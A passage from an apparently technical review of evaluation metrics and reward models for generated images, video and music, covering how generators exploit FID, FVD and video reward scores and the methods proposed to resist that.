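where z is the picture's feature and σ is a standard deviation. Let σ(real) be 1. If the generator's output varies too little, with σ(gen) = 0.5, a picture at z = 0 gets −0.25 and one at z = 3 gets +8.75. If the output varies too much, with σ(gen) = 2, the same two pictures get +2 and −2.5. The reward therefore has to be recalculated as training goes on, and Erbach and colleagues keep running estimates of the generated mean and covariance for this purpose.

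The formula has the same weaknesses as FID. For the generator that produces only −1 and +1, the standard deviations match, so every picture gets a reward of zero. When the output varies too little, the reward grows with the square of z. A picture at z = 10 would get +99.75, though real data would practically never contain such a picture.

Erbach and colleagues used MAR-B, which generates ImageNet pictures patch by patch. They left it unchanged and trained a second network to choose the order of the patches. FID fell from 4.09 with a random order to 2.78 with the learned one.

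To check for reward hacking, they also measured Fréchet distances with five encoders that played no part in the reward. Raw distances from different encoders aren't comparable, so they used a ratio that Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*:

ratio = distance from generated pictures to the training photographs / distance from real validation photographs to the training photographs

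Validation photographs, which are real pictures kept out of training, have a ratio of exactly 1. With FIDgrad, MAR-B's average ratio over the five encoders fell from 13.69 to 13.28, an improvement of 3%, compared with 32% for FID. A much simpler change lowered the average further, to 12.82. It kept the random order but erased and regenerated randomly chosen patches 32 times, and generation took only slightly longer. The check found no sign that FIDgrad made pictures worse, but most of its gain in FID didn't carry over to the other encoders.

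### Training on the distance itself

The other approach does not need a score for each picture. Every part of the FID formula is differentiable, so training can in principle follow its gradient. But a reliable estimate requires tens of thousands of pictures, and passing a gradient back through all of them at every training step takes too much computation. Earlier attempts estimated the distance from one small batch, and the estimates were too noisy to work at scale.

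Yang and colleagues' method, FD-loss, estimates the distance over a large set of pictures but trains on a much smaller one. At each step, the generator makes a batch of 1,024 pictures. The software adds their features to a queue of, say, 50,000 recent ones, discards the oldest, and calculates the distance over the whole queue. It passes the gradient back only through the new batch, treating the stored features as constants, so the new pictures change to bring the whole queue closer to the real set.

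A second version stores no individual features. It updates a running mean at every step,

new mean = 0.999 × old mean + 0.001 × batch mean

and does the same for the products of pairs of features, from which the covariance follows.

Yang and colleagues tested both versions on pMF-B, a small ImageNet generator that turns noise into a picture in a single step. Its FID was 3.31 before this training. Estimating the distance from each batch alone worsened it to 3.84, while a queue of 50,000 lowered it to 0.89 and the running averages lowered it to 0.81. A queue of 500,000 lowered it only to 1.22, because many of the queue's features came from outdated versions of the generator. Although FID improved in that run, the average ratio over six encoders worsened from 13.70 to 17.67.

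Real validation photographs have an FID of 1.68, so a generator with an FID of 0.81 scores better than real photographs on a metric meant to measure realism. This is possible because the loss trains the generator toward the exact mean and covariance used in the test, while the validation photographs are a different sample of real pictures.

### Swapping the encoder

FD-loss works with any encoder. Besides Inception, Yang and colleagues tried DINOv2, MAE (which learned by filling in missing parts of pictures) and SigLIP (a vision-language encoder similar to CLIP). The six-encoder ratio in the next table averages over these four plus CLIP and ConvNeXt. No run in the table used CLIP for training, so the CLIP ratio is a held-out metric.

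| Encoders used to train pMF-B | FID | Six-encoder ratio | CLIP ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.31 | 13.70 | 23.30 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 10.81 | 21.07 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 8.47 | 15.83 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 6.63 | 13.19 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 5.85 | 10.84 |
| SigLIP, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 4.20 | 9.81 |
| real validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The four single-encoder runs rank in exactly the opposite order by FID and by the six-encoder ratio. Training on SigLIP more than doubled FID, which would normally count as a failure, but it more than halved the ratio. Yang and colleagues also compared sample pictures and found that generators trained on the newer encoders produced objects with better structure than the generator with the lowest FID.

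The six-encoder ratio somewhat overstates how well these runs did, because it includes the encoders they trained on. It is also dominated by SigLIP and CLIP, which together account for about two thirds of the original generator's 13.70, so a method that does well on those two will look good overall. The CLIP column is a fairer test, and it gives the same ranking. But CLIP and SigLIP were both trained on captioned pictures and probably miss some of the same flaws.

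Training on Inception alone still helped pMF-B, since it lowered the ratio for all six encoders. JiT-B was designed to take 50 denoising steps, and FD-loss retrained it to produce a picture in one. With Inception as the only encoder, JiT-B's FID improved from 3.71 to 0.76, but its six-encoder ratio worsened from 15.65 to 22.48.

Training with SigLIP, Inception and MAE together also produced a one-step generator, but its ratio was 5.53, far better than the 50-step original's. Going from 50 steps to one might reduce quality somewhat, but the choice of encoder evidently mattered more.

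### What people preferred

Yang and colleagues collected 2,929 votes from 17 people, who compared grids of nine pictures from the same ImageNet category and picked the grid with higher visual fidelity. In all three generator families tested, people preferred the versions trained on three encoders to the originals. They also preferred real photographs to the pictures from every generator, including the best one, a larger version of pMF trained on the same three encoders.

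That generator has an FID of 0.77, better than the 1.68 of real photographs, but its six-encoder ratio of 1.89 is worse than theirs. The human votes support the ratio here, but they don't show whether it ranks generators better than FID in general, because the study left out the versions trained on Inception alone. A direct vote between those and the three-encoder versions would be the most informative comparison, especially for JiT-B.

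### Noise that scores better than photographs

FID hacking was a side effect of training in the runs above, but other researchers have done it on purpose to see how far they can push the score.

Chen started with 512 small images of random noise and adjusted their pixels until the mean and covariance of their Inception features were close to those of ImageNet photographs. The images still look like noise. Their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for 512 real photographs that were not in the reference set.

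The gap exaggerates the problem in two ways. Both sets behind the 58.6 are real photographs, so that figure is mostly sampling error from using only 512 pictures. Chen also optimized the noise against the same reference that scored it, so the noise could match even the accidental features of that sample, which fresh photographs can't do. The test does show that unrecognizable images can come close to the mean and covariance of real ones. It doesn't mean that training on FID would produce pure noise, because a generator can't set every pixel freely.

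An older metric, Kernel Inception Distance, also failed to distinguish the noise from the photographs. Chen's measure, ZID, combines six statistics about how similar pictures are within each set. It gave the noise 17.2 and the photographs 0.86, where higher means a bigger departure from the reference. Chen designed ZID as a diagnostic, and it detected noise made to score well on FID, but no one knows how reliable it would be as a training target.

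In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran an attack closer to what a generator might learn. They kept pMF-B fixed and searched for a single pattern that lowers FID when added to every picture. The pattern they found improved FID from 3.31 to 2.56, even though it covers the pictures in visible, fine-grained artifacts. The starting value matches pMF-B's usual score over 50,000 pictures, so a small sample probably didn't distort the result this time. Since the same pattern works for all pictures, a generator could plausibly learn it with a small change to its weights.

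Yang and colleagues showed that a generator trained on Inception-based scores can achieve a better FID while producing visibly flawed images. They trained pMF-B on these scores at 100 times the normal learning rate. The resulting images had unnatural colors and obvious artifacts, and the six-encoder ratio rose to 50.66, yet FID improved from 3.31 to 2.09.

Gao and colleagues call this Fréchet hacking and also observed it in an ordinary training run. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000 of training JiT-B on Inception features, the Inception ratio fell by 29.4% while the CLIP ratio rose by 8.5%. The generator produced images in one step throughout, so the switch from 50 steps can't explain either change.

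### An encoder that keeps changing

Gao and colleagues attribute the problem to the fixed encoder. Its blind spots stay the same throughout training, so the generator has time to learn to exploit them. Adding more fixed encoders leaves fewer blind spots, but those that remain still last the whole run. Their method, AdvFD, therefore adds an encoder that learns during training.

Training alternates between two steps. First, the generator is updated to reduce the Fréchet distance measured with SigLIP, Inception and MAE, plus a weighted distance measured with the trainable encoder. Then the generator is held fixed while the trainable encoder is updated to increase its distance between real and generated pictures. If the generator has learned to produce a pattern that the fixed encoders don't detect, the trainable encoder can increase its distance by becoming sensitive to that pattern. This is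 adversarial training as in a GAN, except that the second network supplies features instead of scoring each picture.

The encoder could cheat by simply making its features bigger. If real features have a standard deviation of 1 and generated ones 0.5, with equal means, the distance is 0.25. Multiply all the features by 10 and it becomes 25, though nothing about the pictures has changed. AdvFD prevents this with a step called whitening:

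whitened feature = (feature − real mean) × (real covariance)^(−½)

After this step, real features always have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the distance in the example is 0.25 at any scale. In practice the correction is approximate, but it is essential. Without it, JiT-B ended up with an FID of 10.69 and a six-encoder ratio of 58.50.

The next table shows JiT-B trained on SigLIP, Inception and MAE, with and without additions. The three-encoder ratio covers ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and CLIP, which none of these runs used for training.

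| Training method | FID | Six-encoder ratio | Held-out three-encoder ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FD-loss | 1.00 | 5.53 | 8.45 |
| FD-loss, trained for as long as AdvFD takes | 1.71 | 7.70 | 8.63 |
| AdvFD with its extra encoder frozen | 1.62 | 11.02 | 8.71 |
| AdvFD | 0.79 | 3.92 | 6.03 |

The second and third rows rule out two simple explanations for AdvFD's advantage, longer training and an additional encoder. AdvFD's extra encoder starts as a copy of Inception, which was the easiest encoder to fool when fixed, yet this worked better than starting from SigLIP or MAE. That fits Gao and colleagues' view that the problem is keeping the encoder fixed, more than Inception itself. In the second row, longer training worsened even FID, which was part of the target. Hacking alone can't explain that, so the longer run may also have been unstable.

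The benefit varied a lot between generators. The held-out ratio improved by 41% for a larger version of JiT but by only 7% for the largest pMF, from 2.69 to 2.50. All of these generators are still well above the 1.00 that real photographs get.

Experiments have not yet shown that AdvFD stops hacking rather than slowing it down. The main evidence is more Fréchet distances and some sample pictures, without human votes like those Yang and colleagues collected. The distances computed with the held-out encoders also compare only means and covariances, so a generator could match these for all three encoders and still produce the wrong pictures. Searching for a single pattern that lowers AdvFD's combined distance would be a more direct test. The experiments cover only ImageNet categories, so how the method would work with text prompts is unknown.

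### When FID works as a target

FID is reasonable as one part of a loss that also includes newer encoders. When Yang and colleagues trained pMF-B on SigLIP and Inception together, FID was 0.89, compared with 7.71 for SigLIP alone, while the six-encoder ratio rose only from 5.85 to 5.95. The estimate needs tens of thousands of recently generated images, and someone must also track the distance on an encoder that isn't in the loss. If that distance starts to rise while FID keeps falling, as it did for JiT-B, the run should stop.

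Training on FID alone can still improve a weak generator for a while, as it did for pMF-B. But FID is no longer a meaningful measure of realism once it drops below the score of real photographs. All the generators trained on Inception alone in Yang and colleagues' main experiments finished below that score, between 0.72 and 0.79, so the differences among them reveal very little about which makes the most realistic pictures.

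FID is the wrong target for training a model to follow prompts. It pools the features of all the pictures, so reassigning every picture to a different prompt would leave the score unchanged. It is also the wrong target for making pictures better than the reference set, because the best possible score goes to a set that matches the reference. When Yang and colleagues retrained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to work in one step, the choice of reference set affected the style of its pictures. They tended toward photorealism when the reference was three million web photographs, and looked like stylized illustrations when it was 60,000 pictures made by GPT-4o. To train for prompt-following and taste, developers still need rewards that judge each picture.

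Fréchet Inception Distance doesn't score single pictures, but this has turned out to be a smaller obstacle than it seemed. FD-loss trains without such a score, and FIDgrad calculates one. Both are limited by how much of a picture's quality the encoder captures, as are reward models built on CLIP.

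## Video reward models and the judgment of motion

Generated video can have faults that no single frame shows. People may slide instead of walk, a dropped cup may hang in the air, and a face may gradually turn into someone else's. Video judges also have far more data to process than image judges. An 81-frame clip at 832 by 480 pixels has about 97 million color values, 123 times as many as a 512 by 512 image. Video judges therefore usually receive only a sample of the frames. A judge that gets eight frames from a five-second clip can miss a hand that melts and re-forms within half a second.

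Labels also take more work to collect, because raters have to watch each clip. *VideoScore* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) needed 20 raters and about four weeks to grade 33,600 clips, though each lasted only one to three seconds.

A simple way to measure a video's smoothness is to check how similar neighboring frames are. In tests by He and colleagues, three such measures rose with people's ratings of consistency (rank correlations of about 0.3) but fell as people saw more movement (−0.31 to −0.38). A frozen clip is perfectly consistent, so a scorer that rewards consistency can end up giving higher scores to videos with less movement.

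### A video distance that underrates flicker

FVD, the video version of FID, applies the Fréchet formula to features from I3D, a network trained to recognize human actions. In *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, Ge, Mahapatra and colleagues (2024) tested how much FVD responds to faults in motion. They warped real clips to make two sets. One had the same mild distortion in every frame. The other had a slightly weaker distortion that changed from frame to frame, which made the clips flicker badly. The steady clips scored 317.10 and the flickering ones 310.52, so by FVD the flickering clips were closer to the originals, though most people would choose the steady ones.

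I3D was trained to name the action in a video, which is probably why its features record flicker poorly. Its training videos contain a saxophone only in the category "playing saxophone", so the network can name that action by detecting the instrument, whatever the musician's hands are doing. Features can work well for this task without recording flicker.

Ge and colleagues got a more extreme result with frozen clips. They generated 16,384 clips, replaced each with 16 copies of its first frame, and selected 2,048 of them to get a low FVD. For one generator of time-lapse skies, the selected frozen clips scored 115.6, better than the 157.1 for its ordinary moving clips. Skies are an easy case because they change slowly. For the same type of generator trained on human actions, the frozen clips scored 716, worse than the moving clips' 562.

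Changing the encoder fixes much of this. VideoMAE-v2 learned from unlabeled videos by filling in hidden parts. Adding flicker to warped clips raised the distance five times as much with its features as with I3D's. The selected frozen skies scored 363, far worse than the moving ones at 175. Ge and colleagues also compared two networks of similar size trained on the same videos. The network trained to fill in hidden parts responded much more to flicker than the one trained to name actions, so the training task seems to matter most.

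In October 2026, Lee and Kim used their method of splitting a Fréchet distance into directions to locate the effect of flicker. They found ten directions along which a steady distortion moves the features of real clips, and ten along which flicker moves them further. For clips with flickering motion blur, the steady-distortion directions accounted for 66% of the I3D distance and the flicker directions for 27%. With VideoMAE-v2, the shares were 18% and 61%. The I3D distance for these clips therefore mainly reflects blur, while the VideoMAE-v2 distance mainly reflects flicker. The two groups of directions overlap, so the shares can't be added.

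The decomposition also works on a real generator, for which no matching steady set exists. For clips from ModelScope, an early text-to-video model, 29% of the I3D distance lies along the steady-distortion directions and 15% along the flicker directions, while the VideoMAE-v2 distance is more evenly balanced, with just under 10% along each. Together, the two groups cover only 18% of the VideoMAE-v2 distance. Most of the difference between ModelScope's clips and real ones therefore comes from something else, so a better FVD with the new encoder doesn't necessarily mean better motion.

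### VideoScore, VisionReward and VideoAlign

FVD scores collections of clips, so training on individual clips needs reward models. Three have been especially influential. VideoScore was trained on ratings on a short scale. *VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) replaced ratings with yes-or-no questions, and *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected preference pairs for the model now usually called VideoAlign. VideoAlign's accuracy in the table comes from a later test in *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025).

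| Reward model | Labeled clips | What it scores | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoScore, June 2024 | 33,600 generated, plus 4,000 real ones given top marks | visual quality, consistency over time, amount of motion, match to prompt, factual consistency | 78.5% on GenAI-Bench |
| VisionReward, December 2024 | 33,000, including 3,000 real ones | 64 questions in nine dimensions | 72.1% on its own test |
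| VideoAlign, January 2025 | 108,000, in 182,000 pairs | visual quality, motion quality, match to prompt | 71.6% on physical faults and deformity |

Each accuracy comes from a different test, so the column doesn't rank the models. The first two rows are out of date because they describe clips from generators that are more than two years old.

Even then, it was unclear how much these models had learned about time. In Xu and colleagues' tests on GenAI-Bench, PickScore, built for still images, scored 75.4%, ahead of VisionReward at 74.4% and VideoScore at 71.4%. VisionReward beat PickScore by about ten points on VisionReward's own test, but it had an advantage there because the test clips came from the same three generators as its training clips.

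VisionReward adds up weighted answers to its 64 questions, much as AutoRubric-T2I later did for images. Annotators gave the same answer 89% of the time. Agreement was less reliable for VideoScore's ratings. In one trial, raters matched on visual quality 79% of the time, but their agreement after correcting for chance was only 0.09, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give.

VideoAlign's annotators could also declare a tie, and Liu and colleagues adapted the Bradley–Terry model to use these votes:

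P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + θ e^r(B))

P(B beats A) has the same form with A and B swapped, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. With θ set to 5, two clips with equal scores tie two thirds of the time, and each wins one time in six. A model trained without ties often gave tied clips quite different scores, while the model trained with ties kept their scores close.

The same annotators had rated every clip from 1 to 5, so Liu and colleagues could compare training on pairs with training on ratings. Pairs gave higher accuracy at every amount of data they tried. The researchers also had the network produce its scores for visual and motion quality before it processes the prompt, so the prompt can't affect those scores.

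Later reward models use more elaborate methods. *VideoScore2* (2025) describes a successor that writes out its reasoning before it scores a clip. For *FIRM-Video* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 29,348 clips labeled by an automated pipeline instead of people. The pipeline lists the people, objects and actions in a clip, writes questions about each, and uses a proprietary model to look for violations.

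Zhang and colleagues compared several judges with human experts on 250 clips, using a five-point scale. GPT-5's average error was 0.62 points for how well a clip matched its prompt, but 1.66 for "world coherence", which covers physics, motion and stable shapes. Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were 0.77 and 1.27. FIRM-Video's were 0.65 and 0.86, slightly worse than GPT-5's on the prompt but much better on coherence. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models that may have narrowed the gap, but the pattern suggests that checking what is in a video is much easier for a general model than checking how it moves.

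Video datasets remain smaller than the largest image ones. *GenRM-Flow* (2026), from November, had 40 annotators compare clips on motion quality alone and kept 84,597 pairs. For images, HPSv3 used 1.17 million pairs and Arena's model used about five million votes.

### Motion scores that prefer frozen clips

An easy way to test a motion score is to damage the motion without changing the individual frames. Li, Gao and colleagues did this with 120 AI-edited videos in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (November 2026). They made three altered versions of each clip. One showed every second frame twice, another showed every fourth frame four times, and the third repeated the first frame throughout.

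VideoAlign's motion-quality score ranked one of the altered versions first in 98% of cases. In direct comparisons, the frozen clip scored higher than the original 93% of the time. By contrast, 25 raters in a separate study gave 96% of their votes to the original over the version with doubled frames.

VideoScore ranked an altered version first in 80% of cases, and VideoAlign's overall score did so in 76%. Both are close to the 75% expected from random picks, since three of the four candidates were altered. These overall scores were mostly insensitive to the damage, whereas the motion-quality score tended to rank damaged versions higher.

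The votes may be part of the cause. A clip with little movement has fewer chances to go wrong, so a scorer can learn that stillness predicts a win, even if no rater would choose a frozen copy of a good clip. Li and colleagues cite an earlier method, DenseDPO, that counters a bias toward low motion in preference data by comparing clips with matching movement.

The network's features are also a problem. Li and colleagues started from their own reward model, built on a vision-language model with 32 billion parameters. A simple classifier using its features could tell frozen clips from originals 96% of the time, but clips with doubled frames only 53%, about the same as guessing. They then gave the network an extra input, the pixel differences between neighboring frames, and trained it on pairs of original and altered clips. Some altered clips had randomly shaken frames, so that the model wouldn't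 simply reward movement. The new model chose the original every time, including over the doubled-frame version. With the same training but without the extra input, the model did no better than chance on that version.

These biases affect training. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned two video generators on VideoScore, movement fell by 21% in the first and 42% in the second. With their own reward model, it rose by 1% and 9%. The second generator's results come from only eight source clips. Image rewards can also reduce movement because they score clips frame by frame, so *NoisEasier* (2026) adds a separate reward for movement.

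### SoliReward: one clip, pass or fail

Lian and colleagues thought much of the trouble came from the labels. When two clips are about equally good, an annotator who has to pick one is close to guessing. The same problem arises on a five-point scale when a clip falls between two scores. In SoliReward, annotators therefore see one clip at a time and judge whether it passes or fails on a specific point, such as deformed subjects, implausible physics or a mismatch with the prompt.

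To test this, five annotators labeled some clips both ways. They agreed 77% of the time on pass or fail and 55% of the time on comparisons. That gap exaggerates the benefit, because random answers match more often when there are only two options. The published statistics imply chance agreement of about 55% for pass or fail and 30% for comparisons. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.49 and 0.35, a smaller but still useful improvement. This finding doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues' result, since they compared pairwise judgments with five-point ratings rather than with pass or fail labels.

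#### Building pairs across prompts

Pass-or-fail labels don't directly give the fine-grained score that reinforcement learning needs. SoliReward gets one by turning the labels into preference pairs. Every clip that passes should score higher than every clip that fails, even if one shows a man doing squats and the other a woman waving. A hundred passes and a hundred failures give 10,000 possible pairs, although they contain only 200 human judgments.

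Training the reward model on pairs of clips from different prompts worked about as well as training it on pairs from the same prompt. Accuracy on clips from other generators was 79.5% with cross-prompt pairs and 79.2% with same-prompt pairs, but cross-prompt pairs can also use prompts that have only one clip. The full dataset has 250,000 clips for training and 50,000 for testing, from 20,000 prompts. Lian and colleagues drew 350,000 pass–fail pairs from it.

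#### Keeping good clips close together

With pass–fail pairs alone, nothing limits how much the scores of good clips can differ. One clip might get an enormous score for some irrelevant feature, and a generator in training would then learn to produce that feature. Lian and colleagues added 150,000 pairs in which both clips pass, with the loss

loss = −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d)

where d is the difference between the two scores. The loss is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. They didn't tie failures to each other, because one deformed hand can be much worse than another.

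Methods like Flow-GRPO divide by the standard deviation of each group, so shrinking all the gaps between scores by the same factor would change nothing. The benefit must come from fewer outliers. If one clip in a group of eight scores 1 and the rest score 0, it gets a grade of +2.65. If four clips score 1 and four score 0, the good ones get +1 each. Consistent with this, Lian and colleagues found smaller grades for the top clips when they used their loss.

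The extra pairs raised the reward model's accuracy only from 77.6% to 78.3%, but they seem to have made it more useful for training. Lian and colleagues used both versions to train HunyuanVideo, an open generator, and measured "human fidelity" on VBench-2.0, a benchmark for video generators. The score was 0.869 with the ordinary loss and 0.900 with theirs. A third version, with an added penalty that pushed scores toward a plain pass or fail, was just as accurate but reached only 0.883. As with the image-editing models that Bai and colleagues compared, accuracy did not reliably predict how useful a model was in training.

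#### Results on physics, deformity and the prompt

| Test | SoliReward | Best earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| physics and deformity, familiar generator | 78.5% | 67.4% (VideoPhy) |
| physics and deformity, other generators | 80.1% | 71.6% (VideoAlign) |
| match to prompt, familiar generator | 79.0% | 54.9% (VideoPhy) |
| match to prompt, other generators | 60.3% | 60.5% (VideoPhy) |

SoliReward was trained on this kind of label and the earlier models weren't, so some lead is expected. Its advantage in judging physics and deformity persists on clips from newer generators such as Veo 3, but its advantage in judging whether a clip matches its prompt disappears. A deformed limb probably looks much the same whichever generator made it. Judging a match requires understanding the prompt, and better generators may depart from the prompt in subtler ways.

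Training HunyuanVideo on SoliReward's physics and deformity score raised its human fidelity score from 0.843 to 0.900, while training on VideoAlign's motion-quality score raised it to 0.870. A separate run to improve how well videos match the prompt raised the semantic score on VBench, an older benchmark, from 0.733 to 0.754, while training on VideoAlign's prompt score raised it to 0.742.

The clips may also have moved less, but Lian and colleagues don't report how much movement they contain. Their second check, VideoAlign's motion-quality score, rose from −0.10 to 0.33, but frozen clips score higher on that measure. About two thirds of the gain in human fidelity came from one component, whether a person keeps the same identity throughout the clip, which is also easier when the person barely moves. The available evidence can't settle whether SoliReward caused stillness. Counting how many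 clips move before and after training would be an easy way to find out.

### CoRe: hacking inside the generator

Decoding a generator's compressed representation into video takes a lot of computation, so some video reward models score the representation directly, as DiNa-LRM does for still images. *CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied how this goes wrong in the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1, an open video generator. The paper's reward model is a small network, called the reward head, that takes its features from one of the generator's own layers. The reward's gradient therefore reaches the generator by a very short path, without passing through a decoder.

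When the reward head was fixed and nothing else restrained training, the reward nearly reached its maximum within about 20 updates. The videos were blurry by update 15, showed grid patterns by update 24 and had collapsed by update 100. Adding the ordinary flow-matching loss as a restraint slowed this down but led to a different failure. "Dynamic degree" in the next table is VBench's measure of how many clips contain substantial motion.

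| Updates | Reward | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 68.1 | 67.9 | 96.4 |
| 500 | 0.67 | 54.2 | 67.1 | 97.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 27.8 | 64.2 | 97.6 |

The generator earned more reward while making far fewer moving clips. Subject consistency also rose, so someone who tracked only that metric would have seen an improvement. In another run with a fixed reward, motion stayed about the same but imaging quality fell to 60.0, so a generator can also hack this reward without reducing motion.

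Su and colleagues blame the generator's drift away from the clips the reward head was trained on. By the end of one run, generated clips formed a separate cluster in the reward head's features, and nearly all of them scored high.

#### Updating the reward model during training

CoRe keeps retraining the reward head as the generator changes. Each round uses a prompt with two clips from a preference dataset, one preferred and one rejected, and a clip that the generator has just made. The reward head takes ten training steps with the loss

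loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(generated)) − ½ log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The first term trains the reward model to score the preferred clip above the generator's current output, and needs no new human votes. On its own, this term would reward anything that makes generated clips harder to tell from the dataset. The second term compares two clips from the dataset, which keeps the scores partly tied to quality.

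The generator then takes one step. Its reward loss is the preferred clip's score minus the generated clip's score, or zero if the generated clip scores higher. If the preferred clip scores 0.4 and the generated clip scores 0.1, the loss is 0.3. If the generated clip scores 0.5, the loss is zero, and scoring even higher doesn't reduce it further. The reward loss was zero in 44% of the generator's steps. Two more terms pull the generated clip's features toward those of the preferred clip and keep the generator close to its original training.

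The limits on the generator were essential. When Su and colleagues updated the reward head but trained the generator to reach a fixed high score, dynamic degree first rose to 89.7 and then fell to 19.4. Replacing the fixed score with the preferred clip's score kept dynamic degree near its starting level, at 69.4. Pulling features toward the preferred clip added another 12 to 15 points. This last gain may come more from imitation than from the reward, since Su and colleagues say the generator copies the preferred clip's camera and object motion.

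#### How much CoRe helped

Su and colleagues report that CoRe raised Wan2.1's total VBench score from 83.96 to 84.92 and its VBench-2.0 score from 56.3 to 58.0. Training took about two hours on four GPUs. The detailed results are less clear because the main text and the appendix give different figures for CoRe at the same step.

| Generator | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency | Average of six scores |
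|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 68.1 | 67.9 | 96.4 | 81.4 |
| updated reward, fixed target, step 300 | 89.7 | 63.8 | 95.6 | 83.6 |
| the same run, step 750 | 19.4 | 62.1 | 97.5 | 73.4 |
| CoRe, main text | 86.7 | 64.4 | 92.9 | 84.1 |
| CoRe, appendix, two settings | 81.9 and 84.7 | 61.2 and 61.5 | 91.4 and 91.2 | 81.0 and 81.4 |

CoRe's average score is no better than the untrained generator's in the appendix's figures. It is higher in the main text's figures, but the whole gain comes from dynamic degree, and the average of the other five scores falls slightly, from 84.1 to 83.5. Both sets of figures show that CoRe's clips have more motion but lower imaging quality and subject consistency than before training.

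So CoRe kept its videos from gradually losing motion, at least for the few hundred steps that Su and colleagues tested. It is harder to say whether its videos are better overall, because more motion isn't always an improvement and the paper reports no human votes on whether people prefer the livelier clips to the sharper ones.

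## Fréchet Audio Distance and reward models for generated music

Generated music, like video, can be fine at every second and still fail as a whole, because the tempo drifts or the ending doesn't fit the rest of the song. For years, developers evaluated generated music mainly with Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD), which needs no listeners. Open reward models trained on people's votes are more recent, and they have far fewer votes to learn from than image reward models do.

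### A metric for cleaning up recordings

Kevin Kilgour and colleagues proposed FAD in 2018 to evaluate music enhancement, the task of removing noise and distortion from a recording. FAD applies the same formula as FID to features from VGGish, a network trained to classify sounds. VGGish processes about one second of audio at a time, so its features can capture a hiss or the sound of a piano but not how a melody develops over half a minute. This limit hardly matters for enhancement, because noise affects every second of a recording.

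Text-to-music generators improved sharply in early 2023, and their developers adopted FAD. Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans (2026), in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio*, call it the default automatic metric for most of the period since. An enhanced recording can be compared with the clean original, but there is no single correct output for a prompt such as "relaxed jazz". Researchers instead compare a generator's output with a collection of other music, and their choice of collection affects the result. The popular MusicCaps collection includes clips whose captions describe them as low-quality.

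### Listener tests of FAD

FAD works well for judging compressed audio, a task close to its original purpose. Biswas and Villemoes (2025), in *Towards Evaluating Generative Audio*, used 66 listeners' ratings of 24 excerpts of speech, music and mixed sound that codecs had compressed heavily. They measured the Fréchet distance between each compressed excerpt and its original. The rank correlation between distance and ratings was 0.52 with one version of the CLAP encoder, the audio counterpart of CLIP, and 0.88 with a version trained on music. With most encoders, FAD also did better than maximum mean discrepancy, the measure that CMMD uses for images.

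Grötschla, Solak and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies*, tested FAD on generated music. They had 12 generators produce 500 clips each, and more than 2,500 people made 15,600 comparisons between ten-second clips. Half the questions asked which clip people preferred, and half asked which better fitted a description.

The published scores imply a rank correlation between FAD and human preference of 0.48 with VGGish and 0.85 with music-trained CLAP. People liked the commercial generator Suno v3.5 best, but FAD with VGGish ranked it seventh. It ranked a version of AudioLDM 2 fourth that people had ranked eleventh.

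People also preferred clips from Suno and Udio, another commercial generator, to the real tracks in the study's reference collection. Like FID, FAD can't give a generator a better score for being better than the reference collection.

In *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences*, Huang, Novack and colleagues (2025) found much weaker agreement. They collected MusicPrefs, an open dataset of votes on seven open generators. Crowdworkers judged 2,520 pairs of clips, 120 for each pair of generators, without seeing the prompts. They voted separately on fidelity and musicality, and the two votes matched in only 61% of pairs, so a single vote on overall quality would have hidden many disagreements.

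Huang and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which counts how many pairs of generators a metric puts in the right order. Seven generators make 21 pairs. FAD with VGGish got 12 right and 9 wrong, so

τ = (12 − 9) / 21 = 0.14

Chance alone could easily produce this result (p = 0.77). In all nine errors, FAD put one of three other generators ahead of a version of MusicGen, an open generator from Meta, although people ranked all three versions of MusicGen above everything else. Computing FAD with CLAP features also gave 0.14.

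The next table compares all three studies using Spearman's rank correlation. The values for the two music studies are calculated from their published scores and rankings.

| Study | What people judged | FAD with VGGish | FAD with CLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biswas and Villemoes | compressed recordings | not tested | 0.52 to 0.88 |
| Grötschla and colleagues | clips from 12 generators | 0.48 | 0.85 |
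| Huang and colleagues | clips from 7 generators | 0.04 | 0.21 |

The correlations of 0.85 and 0.21 may not conflict, because seven generators are too few to measure a correlation well. The usual 95% confidence interval around 0.21 runs from about −0.65 to 0.83. Grötschla and colleagues also included three commercial generators that were much better than the rest, and without them the correlation falls from 0.85 to 0.70.

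The listeners in the two studies didn't fully agree either. Riffusion, an early open generator, came last in MusicPrefs, but in the larger study it was roughly level with the small and medium versions of MusicGen. The evidence supports using FAD with a music-trained encoder to detect large differences in quality, but not to rank similar generators, as many papers do.

### MAD: comparing clusters instead of averages

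Huang and colleagues looked for a better metric by damaging music in controlled ways. They made 11 sets of clips for each kind of damage, from mild to severe, and checked whether a metric put the sets in the right order. In one test they added noise, and in another they shifted the timing and pitch of notes in digital scores and rendered the scores as clean audio. In the other two, they reduced how much music a generator could take into account and how varied its prompts were.

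Most metrics detected noise. Wrong notes were much harder to detect, and metrics using VGGish features performed close to randomly on them. Standard FAD's average τ over the four tests was 0.49.

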